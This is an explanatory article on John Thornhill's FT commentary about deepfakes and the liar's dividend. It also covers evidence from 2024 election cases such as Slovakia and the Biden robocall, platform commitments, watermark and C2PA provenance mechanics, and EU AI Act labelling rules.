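# John Thornhill on deepfakes, AI disinformation and the 2024 elections

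## What Thornhill has said about deepfakes and elections

John Thornhill is the innovation editor of the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper, where he writes a weekly technology column. He joined the paper in 1989, was its Moscow correspondent in 1994 and became innovation editor in 2016. He has also been its Asia editor, Paris bureau chief, Europe editor, news editor and deputy editor, according to the notes to his interview on the podcast Keen On. He founded Sifted, an FT-backed site about European start-ups. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, lists him as a host of the FT's technology podcast, Tech Tonic.

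Thornhill was writing about AI-made fakes by 2019. He made his main argument about them in July 2021. He worried less that fakes would deceive people than that people who know how easily a recording can be faked would stop believing genuine ones.

### The terms, and the fear of 2024

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is the kind that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. In *The news media coverage of organisational deepfake risks*, a master's thesis on the FT's reporting, Yip (2023) explains that people usually make deepfakes by feeding footage of two people into an algorithm, which learns to replace one face with the other. Imitating the voice as well makes the result more convincing. The tools are cheap and require little technical or artistic skill.

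A cheap fake is misleading content made without AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* gives two examples from 2024. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for US president, so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, who then appeared to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content among the falsehoods it recorded about the 2024 US election.

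Either sort of fake can serve as disinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive people. Misinformation is a wider term that doesn't require that intent. A voter who shares the Gandhi clip in good faith spreads misinformation, while the person who edited it was presumably engaged in disinformation.

Much of the alarm about 2024 arose because so many countries were due to vote soon after cheap generative AI had reached the public. Before then, making a convincing fake of a politician had taken some skill and time. 2024 became known as the "super election year", a phrase that the Munich Security Conference, an annual forum on security policy, uses in its account of AI-made disinformation. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) describe a two-part recurrent fear that generative AI would make voters easier to influence and that it would make potent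 falsehoods easier to produce and spread.

### The liar's dividend

Thornhill's FT column of 28 October 2019 was titled "New tools are evolving in the fight against deepfakes". He was therefore following the search for countermeasures five years before the 2024 elections, though it is unclear from the title alone which tools he meant or how far he trusted them.

"Deepfakes threaten to inflate the 'liar's dividend'", published on 29 July 2021, is Thornhill's most important column on the subject. The American law professors Chesney and Citron coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, once people know that fakes are common. Thornhill ranked this above the other dangers of deepfakes. In a sentence that Yip quotes, he wrote that they inflate the dividend, "making everyone question everything and devaluing the currency of truth".

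The mechanism works even when nobody has faked the event in question. Suppose a genuine recording catches a minister taking a bribe, and the minister calls it a deepfake. Voters who have heard about deepfakes and cannot examine the file themselves now have a reason to doubt it. How strong a reason depends on how common they believe fakes to be. A voter who thinks one such clip in a hundred is fake, and who cannot tell by looking, should give the recording a 99 per cent chance of being genuine. For a voter who thinks one in three is fake, the chance falls to about 67 per cent and the minister's denial starts to sound plausible, even though the recording and the true number of fakes in circulation are the same.

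Thornhill's comparison with counterfeit money fits this well. A shopkeeper who accepts a counterfeit note loses money, but if enough counterfeits are in circulation, or if people merely think so, shopkeepers begin to refuse real notes too.

Chesney and Citron warn that as awareness of deepfakes grows, even people who are never fooled by one may come to distrust every recording. A newspaper column about the liar's dividend must therefore add a little to it, as must the many warnings that preceded the 2024 elections. Counting the deepfakes that circulated in a campaign cannot show whether Thornhill was right, because he described harm to trust in authentic material. To test his claim, a researcher would have to look at what happens when politicians deny real recordings, and at whether people believe genuine footage less than they used to.

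A case from Gabon gives some idea of what such doubt can do. Thornhill's FT colleague Elaine Moore wrote about it two weeks after his column, and Yip retells it. In 2018, some people who were convinced that Gabon's government was concealing the president's death dismissed a video of him as a deepfake. Nobody proved that it was one, but the suspicion helped to set off a coup attempt. The case is closer to the general condition Thornhill described, in which everyone questions everything, than to the liar's dividend, since no wrongdoer was escaping blame. It is hard to judge how much the video mattered beside Gabon's other political troubles.

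### Pornography and the platforms

In the 2021 column, Thornhill also wrote that much deepfake content had a "more sinister intent". He cited a 2019 study in which 96 per cent of deepfake videos were non-consensual face-swapping pornography targeting celebrities or civil rights campaigners.

That number puts the fear about elections in proportion, at least for 2019, because the overwhelming majority of deepfakes were a form of sexual abuse and political forgeries can have made up only a small share. Still, one political fake might do more damage than a thousand others, and sexual deepfakes can affect politics too. The Munich Security Conference estimates that sexually explicit fakes of women make up 90 percent of all deepfakes, and reports that disinformation actors increasingly use them to push women out of political and public life. Such a video can affect an election without deceiving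 any voters if it leads a woman to decide not to stand for office.

Thornhill's other point, in Yip's summary of the column, was that technology companies design their algorithms to win clicks and page views, and those algorithms allow deepfakes to spread. The companies gain large audiences, and the people who make the content may even earn advertising revenue from it. On this view, the business model is the problem, because companies that sell attention have little commercial reason to slow the spread of fakes, which attract a lot of it. Chesney and Citron observe that people are more likely to share a deepfake the more salacious and negative it is, and they cite research which found that online hoaxes spread ten times faster than accurate stories.

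The argument about algorithms is persuasive as an account of motive, but it does not establish what any platform did in a particular campaign, because companies also answer to advertisers, regulators and users who dislike being deceived. It is also less certain that this argument is Thornhill's own. Yip quotes him word for word on the previous two points but only paraphrases him here. Yip was researching how the FT covers the risks of deepfakes to companies, and some of the emphasis may be Yip's.

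### From 2023 onwards

Thornhill returned to the subject on 9 March 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT's release, in a forty-minute interview about his career, Media Masters' *John Thornhill* (2023). The date comes from the interview's podcast directory entry. The same interview also appears under the name Media Focus. According to the summary there, he worries that deepfakes and AI are advancing so fast that telling truth from lies is becoming "almost impossible", but he "ultimately sees this as an opportunity for consumers". The summary doesn't explain the opportunity.

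If the summary is accurate, Thornhill had gone further than he did in 2021. The liar's dividend requires only that people believe fakes are common and convincing. The claim that truth and lies are almost impossible to tell apart is about what people can perceive, which experiments can test. It also implies a wider danger, because people who cannot tell the two apart may accept a fake as easily as they reject a genuine recording. But the podcast's makers chose the wording, and they had an episode to promote, so "almost impossible" may be stronger than anything Thornhill said. The hopeful ending is surprising either way, because consumers are the people the fakes deceive.

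Several of Thornhill's other pieces may say less about deepfakes than their titles suggest. Utrecht University's *Interview with John Thornhill ‘The AI race is generating a dual reality’* (2024) dates the column of that name to 18 April 2024, during the election season, but doesn't describe its argument, so the "dual reality" could be economic or visual. The Benton Institute's *John Thornhill* excerpts "AI is the frenemy of freedom", which opens with a New York company that used facial recognition to keep lawyers out of its venues, including Madison Square Garden, because their firms were suing it. The danger in that example comes from a machine correctly identifying real people rather than from deepfakes.

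These pieces do give a sense of his general attitude to AI, which is mixed. The word "frenemy" means both friend and enemy. The Keen On notes for Andrew Keen's interview with him at DLD, a technology conference, present him as someone who separates truth from fiction in "today's AI hysteria". The 2023 interview is similarly mixed, with a grave warning followed by an opportunity.

Hannah Murphy, an FT technology reporter in San Francisco, rather than Thornhill, presented Tech Tonic's two episodes on deepfakes, according to the Financial Times' *The trouble with deepfakes*. The first was subtitled "Liar's dividend", a term Thornhill also used in his 2021 column.

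### What his words can settle

Thornhill's comments predate the 2024 elections and mainly concern how great the danger was, rather than what harm occurred, whether the platforms did enough, or whether watermarks and provenance records help. He said which danger was the greatest but put no probability on it, and neither the 2021 column, as Yip reports it, nor the 2023 summary contains a forecast that fakes would swing a vote. Simon and Altay's conclusion that the outsized effects predicted for 2024 did not happen therefore counts more against other people's predictions than against his.

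Thornhill gave only one figure for the harm that did occur, and it was for pornography and five years old. He gave a reason to expect the platforms to do too little, but he did not judge their conduct in 2024. He did not answer the last question, about watermarks and provenance records, in any of these statements. Watermarks are signals that a developer places in AI-made content so that a detector can recognise it later, and provenance records show where a piece of media came from and how someone edited it. The closest he came to discussing either was in the title of his 2019 column on new tools.

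## How a fake could change a vote, and what the evidence shows

A fake can change an election result only if several things happen in turn, and each of them can fail.

1. Someone makes the fake. This step seldom fails now that the tools are cheap.
2. The fake spreads. It goes nowhere if nobody with an audience shares it, or if a platform removes it early.
3. It reaches voters who could be swayed. It is wasted on committed supporters of either side.
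4. Those voters believe it. They may not if they distrust the source or hear a convincing denial in time.
5. They act on it, by switching sides or staying at home. Many won't, because party loyalty or the cost of living matters more to them.

A fake can reach many people and still change few votes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people see a fake, a tenth of them are undecided, a fifth of the undecided believe it and one believer in twenty acts on it. The fake changes 100 votes. If AI makes it twice as convincing, it changes 200, which could decide a village council election but would very rarely decide a national one.

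### Slovakia, September 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, an audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a well-known journalist, Monika Tódová. The conversation never happened. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that the clip spread on social networks and by chain email, and that tens of thousands of people heard it. Both quickly denied it, but Slovak law bars the media from discussing election developments just before a vote, which made the denials harder to publicise.

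Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, lost to Smer, the party of the pro-Russian former prime minister Robert Fico. The Slovak Spectator reported that Smer won 22.94 percent to Progressive Slovakia's 17.95, after two exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. Some commentators took the reversal as a sign that a deepfake had swung the election. The exit polls are poor evidence for that because they ask people how they have just voted, so any effect of a clip released two days earlier should already be in the answers. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, offer a simpler explanation: many of Fico's supporters distrust pollsters and would not talk to them.

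The size of the gap is another difficulty. About three million people voted, so five points was roughly 150,000 votes. Each person who switched from Šimečka to Fico would have changed the gap by two votes, so the clip would have had to switch about 75,000 voters. If only tens of thousands heard it, nearly all of them would have had to change sides. But the true audience may have been larger, because the clip also circulated on Telegram, a messaging app where researchers find it hard to count listeners.

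Many Slovaks were ready to believe the clip. De Nadal and Jančárik cite surveys from before the election in which only 18 percent trusted the government and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Prominent politicians also shared the recording. But the people readiest to think that Šimečka would rig a vote were probably not going to vote for him anyway. The clip could still have brought some of them to the polls. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that it did galvanise disenchanted voters, but acknowledges that the analysis is speculative because data are lacking. Tomáš Valášek, the vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, doubted that the fake had worked. In an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he said his party's own analysis suggested that it had done better among voters who decided in the last days. His doubt is somewhat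 more credible because a losing party has a motive to blame a forgery.

De Nadal and Jančárik did not measure votes either. They argue from context, including years of pro-Russian disinformation, weariness with the war in Ukraine and an old affinity with Russia. These factors are enough to explain Fico's victory without the deepfake, but they do not show that the deepfake had no effect.

### New Hampshire, January 2024

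The robocall that imitated Joe Biden is better documented, because a regulator and two courts examined it. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator, describes how Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organised it. On Saturday 20 January he sent a script to an acquaintance, who cloned Biden's voice with ElevenLabs software. The recording cost $150. On Sunday evening, two days before the state's presidential primary, a calling firm placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters. The voice told them to "save your vote for the November election". The caller ID showed the number of a former state party chair who was helping to run a campaign for Biden.

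Kramer reached the right people with a voter list and a calling firm, neither of which required AI. It is less clear whether they believed the call. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that a listener had to accept that the president was personally phoning to discourage voting. American campaigns often send recorded messages from politicians, which makes this more plausible, and one woman who received the call told the former chair that Biden had rung her. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) records that the three voters who later sued all recognised the call as a fake and voted, but people who sue over a robocall are unlikely to be typical of those who received it.

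Turnout exceeded the official forecast of 88,000 Democratic ballots, with 121,152 cast, according to AllSides' *Voter turnout for New Hampshire primary exceeds secretary of state prediction* (2024). The forecast may have been too low, and nobody knows how many people would have voted without the call. But even at the upper limit, with every one of the 9,581 calls keeping one voter at home, the loss would have equalled about 8 percent of the ballots cast. Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won through write-in votes.

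The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges, 11 for voter suppression and 11 for impersonating a candidate. He testified that he had meant to warn people about AI, and his lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). In November 2025 a federal court, in a civil case that Kramer did not contest, ordered him to pay the three voters $22,500 in total. The League of Women Voters, which also sued him, says the judgment permanently bars him from sending deceptive AI robocalls. Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025) reports that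 he has refused to pay either the fine or the damages.

### What researchers counted in 2024

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases that the magazine WIRED had collected of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024. In their review, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they judged that 39 of the cases, or half, involved no intent to deceive. In 22 cases candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning, and in 19 of those they apparently wanted to improve their material rather than mislead anyone. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice used a clone of it to speak to voters.

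For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they then estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a video editor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes outnumbered AI fakes by more than twenty to one, an even wider margin than in the US count.

These findings are good evidence that the falsehoods of 2024 did not need AI, but weaker evidence of how much AI fakery there was. WIRED could list only what somebody had noticed, and a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which began in September 2023, had 133 entries. The cost of copying one clip does not settle the matter either, because a party can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but paying that for each clip would be a real obstacle for someone who wants to make a thousand.

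The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, instead tracked fakes that went viral. By May 2024 it had found signs of AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. It later identified 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined, according to ECCI, a European security research centre. Gizmodo quotes its finding that most exposure was among a minority whose political beliefs already matched the content.

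CETaS found more viral fakes in the US campaign and tracked the spread of three of the best-known ones, according to a summary by Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm. The ten most influential accounts that shared a parody video of Kamala Harris all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, and none appeared to be a bot. The video peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. Another fake showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The ten accounts that did most to spread it included three news organisations and a fact-checker, all of which were reporting that it was false. In one survey, 48 percent of US respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their vote, but people are poor judges of what influenced them.

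CETaS found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected an election result in 2024, its researcher Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*. But it did find other harm. Some users could not tell whether election material was authentic, and pornographic deepfakes distressed female politicians. Rumours also spread that a real British candidate was an AI invention, apparently because his profile picture looked edited, and he received online abuse as a result.

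### Was the fear overblown?

Simon and Altay would have expected fakes to have little effect on votes even without the surveys of 2024, mainly because mass persuasion rarely works. They cite Kalla and Broockman (2017), who combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, added nine of their own and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. If a well-funded campaign with a real candidate can't shift votes, a clip from a stranger is unlikely to. Simon and Altay also argue that attention is scarce, so people don't necessarily see more falsehoods when more are made. People who seek out falsehoods already have plenty, and judge them by whether they fit their view of the world rather than by the quality of the picture. People also pay attention to the source, so a grainy video from the BBC will convince more of them than a perfect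 one from an unknown account.

This argument is strong for the typical fake in a national contest but weaker elsewhere. Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect applies to general elections, where party loyalty strongly influences votes, whereas the New Hampshire contest was a primary within one party. Stockwell expects more risk in local races, where voters may be more open-minded and fewer fact-checkers are watching. De Nadal and Jančárik object that studies finding low exposure often cover a narrow range of countries, and that a small group of believers can have great political influence.

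Small effects are also hard to measure. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), whom Simon and Altay cite, needed an eight-month experiment on two million voters to detect small effects on turnout. Nobody has tested an election deepfake on anything like that scale. CETaS and the Knight authors catalogued fakes and judged their likely influence. Those methods can reasonably rule out the large, visible disruption that many people had predicted, but they would miss a shift of a few thousand votes.

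### Slower damage, and the liar's dividend

Thornhill's main worry was gradual harm to trust, which could happen even if fakes changed no election result. The liar's dividend is the most specific version of this harm, and there are documented attempts to exploit it. In August 2024 Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of the crowd at a Harris rally in Detroit was an AI fake. The claim was easy to refute because thousands of people had been there and several news organisations had filmed the rally. In July, some social media users had insisted that Biden's televised address about his withdrawal from the race was fake, on the grounds that his skin looked the wrong colour. As in Gabon, this was general suspicion rather than a liar's dividend.

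Politicians who dismiss a real scandal as fake do not always win back support. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes five survey experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults learned of real political scandals and then read a politician's claim that the story was false. The denial won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but largely failed when it was video. It did not reduce general trust in the media. The video result counts against the idea that people had already stopped trusting recordings, but the experiments predate the spread of realistic AI video, and people may find the same denial easier to accept now.

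Other evidence points towards wider distrust. In a small German experiment by Weikmann and colleagues (2024), described by Simon and Altay, people who had seen a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. However, they had watched only one short clip, and the researchers didn't check whether the effect lasted. Simon and Altay accept that the liar's dividend is real but think AI adds little to it, because politicians have always denied awkward facts and their supporters have always been inclined to believe them. That may be right about loyal supporters, but it applies less to voters with no strong allegiance, who must decide whether to believe a recording they can't check. The available evidence doesn't show how many of these voters have become more doubtful since 2024.

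### Since 2024

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake video imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, and appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. Connolly denounced it and won with about 63 percent of the vote, so the fake did not decide the result, although it may have kept some of her supporters at home. It complicates Simon and Altay's point about sources, because it copied a broadcaster that people trust. It also needed to fool people only until polling day. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, lists attempts to reduce turnout among the new threats in that year's elections, along with more sophisticated fakes that are harder to debunk.

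In the Dutch election of the same month, researchers found relatively little AI content, but some deepfake posts drew 23 times as much engagement as standard political posts, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). The figure shows that deepfakes could win attention, which Simon and Altay had thought scarce, but it doesn't show that anyone believed them, because engagement includes mockery and angry corrections.

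Campaigns can also pay to reach voters. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads before the US midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Poynter figures cited in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups placed about 90 percent of the ads. Some ads only used AI in place of stock footage, but others were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent of which did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026). The share of seriously misleading ads must be lower, because some undisclosed uses of AI, such as generating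 a sunset, don't deceive anyone about a candidate. Still, the Knight survey's figure of a few dozen known cases worldwide is out of date. Neither the spending nor the number of videos shows whether the ads changed any votes.

AI can also influence voters by arguing with them, without faking anything. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Simon and Altay had written a year earlier that there was no good evidence of such an advantage, but that claim is now out of date.

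Chatbot persuasion seems to depend on a conversation that is openly about the issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their views had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. To use this, a campaign would have to get undecided voters to discuss politics with its chatbot, and they are often the people least interested in doing so.

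## What platforms, watermarks and provenance records can do

Technology companies can make fakes harder to produce, slow their spread and help people check them, though they can't control whether a voter who believes a fake acts on it. On 16 February 2024, less than four weeks after the Biden robocall, 20 companies promised to try all three in an agreement announced at the Munich Security Conference.

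### The Munich accord

Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and Elon Musk's X were among the first to sign AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The accord covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that deceptively imitate candidates or election officials, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. The companies made eight commitments "through 2024". They would develop watermarks and provenance records, assess their AI models for election risks, look for deceptive material on their platforms and deal with what they found. They would also share tools with one another, publish their policies, consult outside experts and teach the public about the risks.

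The accord's wording gave the companies a lot of discretion. They committed to "seeking to detect" deceptive content and "working toward" attaching machine-readable marks "as appropriate". The accord exempted research models and software sold mainly to businesses. The companies acknowledged that cheap fakes, made without AI, could do the same harm, but their commitments applied only to AI-made content and so didn't cover the slowed-down Harris speech or the edited Gandhi clip. They also conceded that no combination of watermarks, metadata and detectors could fully remove the risk.

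Three months later, CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that policymakers and researchers had not seen enough concrete action. The fullest review came in February 2025, by which time 27 companies had signed. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, compared the commitments with what the companies had reported on three occasions. In May 2024 a US senator, Mark Warner, wrote to ask what they were doing, and 85 percent gave him some information. Fewer than half sent a progress report for the accord's website that September, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center's questions in December. On average, the companies' reports addressed about two-thirds of the commitments.

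The quality of the answers also varied. Google gave details, including a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe specific measures. The Brennan Center accepted each company's claims as reported, because the accord set no common measures of progress and gave outsiders no right to audit.

The review is therefore better evidence of what companies reported than of what they did, since a company may have left useful work unreported or described its work too favourably. Frazier takes a more favourable view of the companies. In the subtitle of *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, Frazier (2025) credits AI labs and public policies with helping to safeguard the 2024 votes. They may have helped, but a quiet year is weak evidence that they did, since Simon and Altay would have expected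 fakes to change few votes even if the companies had done nothing.

### Platform rules since 2024

The commitments ran out at the end of 2024, and by then Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had begun to relax its own rules. In April 2024 it announced that it would stop removing videos just because they had been manipulated. It would label them instead, and remove them only if they broke another rule, such as its ban on interfering with voting. That September it moved the label for images edited, rather than generated, with AI into a menu, where fewer users would see it.

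In January 2025, Meta announced a larger change, the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. Until then it had paid independent organisations to check posts and had reduced the reach of those they rated false. It replaced the programme with Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections and rate one another's. Meta publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and a note does not reduce a post's reach.

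The new system looks weaker against a fake released just before a vote. Agreement between opponents takes time, which Šimečka did not have in Slovakia, and the post keeps spreading at full speed in the meantime. But fact-checkers were also slow and few, and Meta had never let them rate politicians' own posts. A correction that both sides endorse may also persuade people who distrust professional fact-checkers. Meta's decision fits Thornhill's argument that platforms have little commercial reason to slow the spread of fakes, although the company said it acted because fact-checkers were politically biased and had caused it to restrict too much legitimate speech.

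### How an image watermark works

A watermark can be detected without anyone having to judge whether a post is misleading. When a generator makes an image, it slightly alters the pixels in a pattern that people cannot see but a machine can read, as heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling* explains. In a common design, the pattern encodes a fixed string of bits (ones and zeros). A detector later estimates each bit from the image and counts how many match the expected string. If the count reaches a threshold, the detector reports that the image carries the watermark.

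The threshold has to be lower than a perfect match because ordinary edits such as compressing, cropping or resizing change a picture's pixels, which makes the detector misread some of the watermark's bits. But a low threshold also lets some unmarked images pass as watermarked by chance.

Suppose the mark has 48 bits and the threshold is 40 matches. In an unmarked photograph there is no pattern to read, so each guess matches with a probability of one half, like a coin toss. The chance of 40 or more matches is

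(C(48,40) + C(48,41) + … + C(48,48)) / 2⁴⁸,

where C(48,40) is the number of ways to choose which 40 of the 48 bits match. The top line comes to about 465 million and the bottom to about 281 trillion, so an unmarked image passes about 1.7 times in a million. That seems negligible until a platform checks 100 million unmarked images, when it should expect about 165 false alarms.

Raising the threshold to 44 cuts the expected number of false alarms to less than 0.1, but the detector misses more marked images. If editing has given each bit a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the share of marked images caught falls from about 95 percent at a threshold of 40 to 47 percent at 44. If heavier editing raises the chance of error to 20 percent, even the lower threshold catches only 36 percent. The example assumes that the guesses for an unmarked image are independent and evenly split. Real photographs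 may not fit those assumptions, so a company has to measure its false alarms on them as well as calculate the expected number.

Even one false alarm can matter in politics. If one of the 165 wrongly flagged images shows a minister taking a bribe, the minister can cite a technology company's detector to support a denial. Someone who learned to copy the watermark onto real photographs could cause a false alarm deliberately. In either case, the watermark would increase the liar's dividend.

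### Why a missing watermark proves nothing

Google's SynthID is the most widely used watermark. It began in August 2023 as a test for a limited set of customers and by May 2026 had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*. Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI have adopted it or work with Google on it, according to Massin (2026) in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

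Many other generators add no mark. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that their makers often have little incentive to do so. Anyone running an open model at home can usually switch the marking off. A forger will therefore choose a tool that adds no mark, or edit a marked image until the detector fails, so the easiest images to identify will be those whose makers weren't trying to hide anything.

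Even the large companies' coverage has gaps. OpenAI puts both a watermark and C2PA data in images, but its *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* warns that coverage varies by product, file type and creation date. OpenAI's public checker handles still images and audio but not yet video, according to a guide by the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters. The checker gives no definitive answer when it finds no signal, maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool* reports. That is the right policy, because an image without a mark could be a real photograph, the output of a generator that doesn't add marks, or a fake that has lost its mark.

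A watermark also helps only if somebody checks for it. By May 2026 people had used the checker in Google's Gemini app 50 million times, PPC Land reports, or about once for every 2,000 marked images and videos. Google is adding detection to its search engine and its Chrome browser, which should make checking easier. These tools would not have helped the New Hampshire voters who heard a cloned Biden voice, because a person answering the phone has no detector. The voice was made with software from ElevenLabs, which has since adopted SynthID. A watermark that survived the phone line might have helped investigators identify the software sooner, but only after the calls had gone out.

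### How a C2PA record works

A watermark can help expose a fake, but it does little to authenticate a genuine recording that a politician denies. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, designed a standard that can be used for both purposes. Apps show the standard's records to users as Content Credentials.

1. A camera or program states what it did, for example that it took a photograph at a certain time or that an AI model generated the image.
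2. It calculates a hash of the file, which is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and includes the hash in the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. If someone edits the file in another program that supports the standard, that program adds its own signed record and refers back to the earlier one.
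5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks that the signature is valid and looks for the signer, or the authority that certified it, on a list of trusted ones.

Each check detects a different kind of tampering. If a forger changes the picture, the hash no longer matches. If the forger rewrites the record to match the new picture, the signature fails. If the forger then signs the new record with their own key, the last check fails because nobody on the list has certified that key.

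None of this stops a forger from deleting the record. Records are also often deleted without bad intent, since platforms, editing tools and file conversions can all remove them, as OpenAI acknowledges, and a screenshot never contains one. A watermark can partly repair the loss, because a unique identifier in it may allow software to find and restore the original record, according to Heise online. Using the two together therefore makes sense, although an image that has lost both is no easier to judge than before.

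When the record does survive, it shows where a file came from, not whether its content is true. A signing camera pointed at a screen showing a deepfake will correctly certify that it took the picture. A real photograph of an old riot keeps its valid signature when someone posts it as yesterday's. In the Gandhi clip, a record might have shown that someone had cut the video, but not that the missing word was "not". The signing equipment can also have faults. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for its Z6III camera after a photographer found a way to make the camera sign an image it had not properly authenticated.

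A missing provenance record is stronger evidence that a clip is fake when more genuine clips have one. For a voter who thinks that one clip in three is fake, and assuming that no fake has a valid record, a missing record raises the probability of a fake from 33 to 34 percent if 5 percent of genuine clips have records, and to 91 percent if 95 percent do. The standard could therefore help a great deal against fakes like the imitation RTÉ bulletin in Ireland, but only after broadcasters sign nearly everything and platforms keep and display the records.

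### Privacy and exclusion

But at 95 percent adoption, if a villager filmed a massacre on an old phone, most viewers would have good reason to doubt the video even though it was genuine. Critics worry that viewers would also doubt videos from people who use free software whose makers can't obtain a trusted certificate, and that the organisations that manage the trusted list would gain power over whose evidence people believe.

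The records can also expose people. A record may contain a name, time or location that could lead the police to someone who filmed them. Removing the name may not be enough, because a key unique to one camera could link all the photographs its owner has published. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that trains people to film abuses, has raised such concerns from within the coalition. It fears that governments will make a voluntary system compulsory and use it to identify journalists and dissidents.

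Supporters reply that nobody has to include a name or location, and that the signer is normally the maker of the device or software, not the user. The standard also lets a later editor remove sensitive statements while leaving a note that something was removed. Anyone may implement it without paying a licence fee. On exclusion, supporters say viewers should never treat the lack of a record as evidence of fakery.

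The replies on privacy are convincing as long as signing remains a free choice. The reply on exclusion is weaker, because viewers will draw conclusions from a missing record once most genuine files have one, and the calculation above suggests they would be right to. This is a particular problem with the liar's dividend, where C2PA has the most to offer. A signed recording of a minister taking a bribe would be much harder to dismiss, but the person who secretly made it has the strongest reason not to sign it.

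### What the law requires

Governments have begun to make marking compulsory. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act divides the responsibility between the companies that provide AI systems and "deployers", the people and organisations that use those systems professionally.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The marks must be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible", according to the European Commission's *Article 50*. Deployers must tell people that a deepfake is artificial, at the latest when they first see or hear it. The provider's hidden mark isn't enough for this, so deployers need a label that people can notice without special tools. For obvious satire or fiction, a less intrusive disclosure is enough. The Act's definition of a deepfake is broader than the usual one because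 it includes realistic fakes of places, objects and events as well as people.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking. iMagazine's Polish report *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) recorded that change on the day. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The last deadline passed only days ago, so it is too early to know how well companies are complying.

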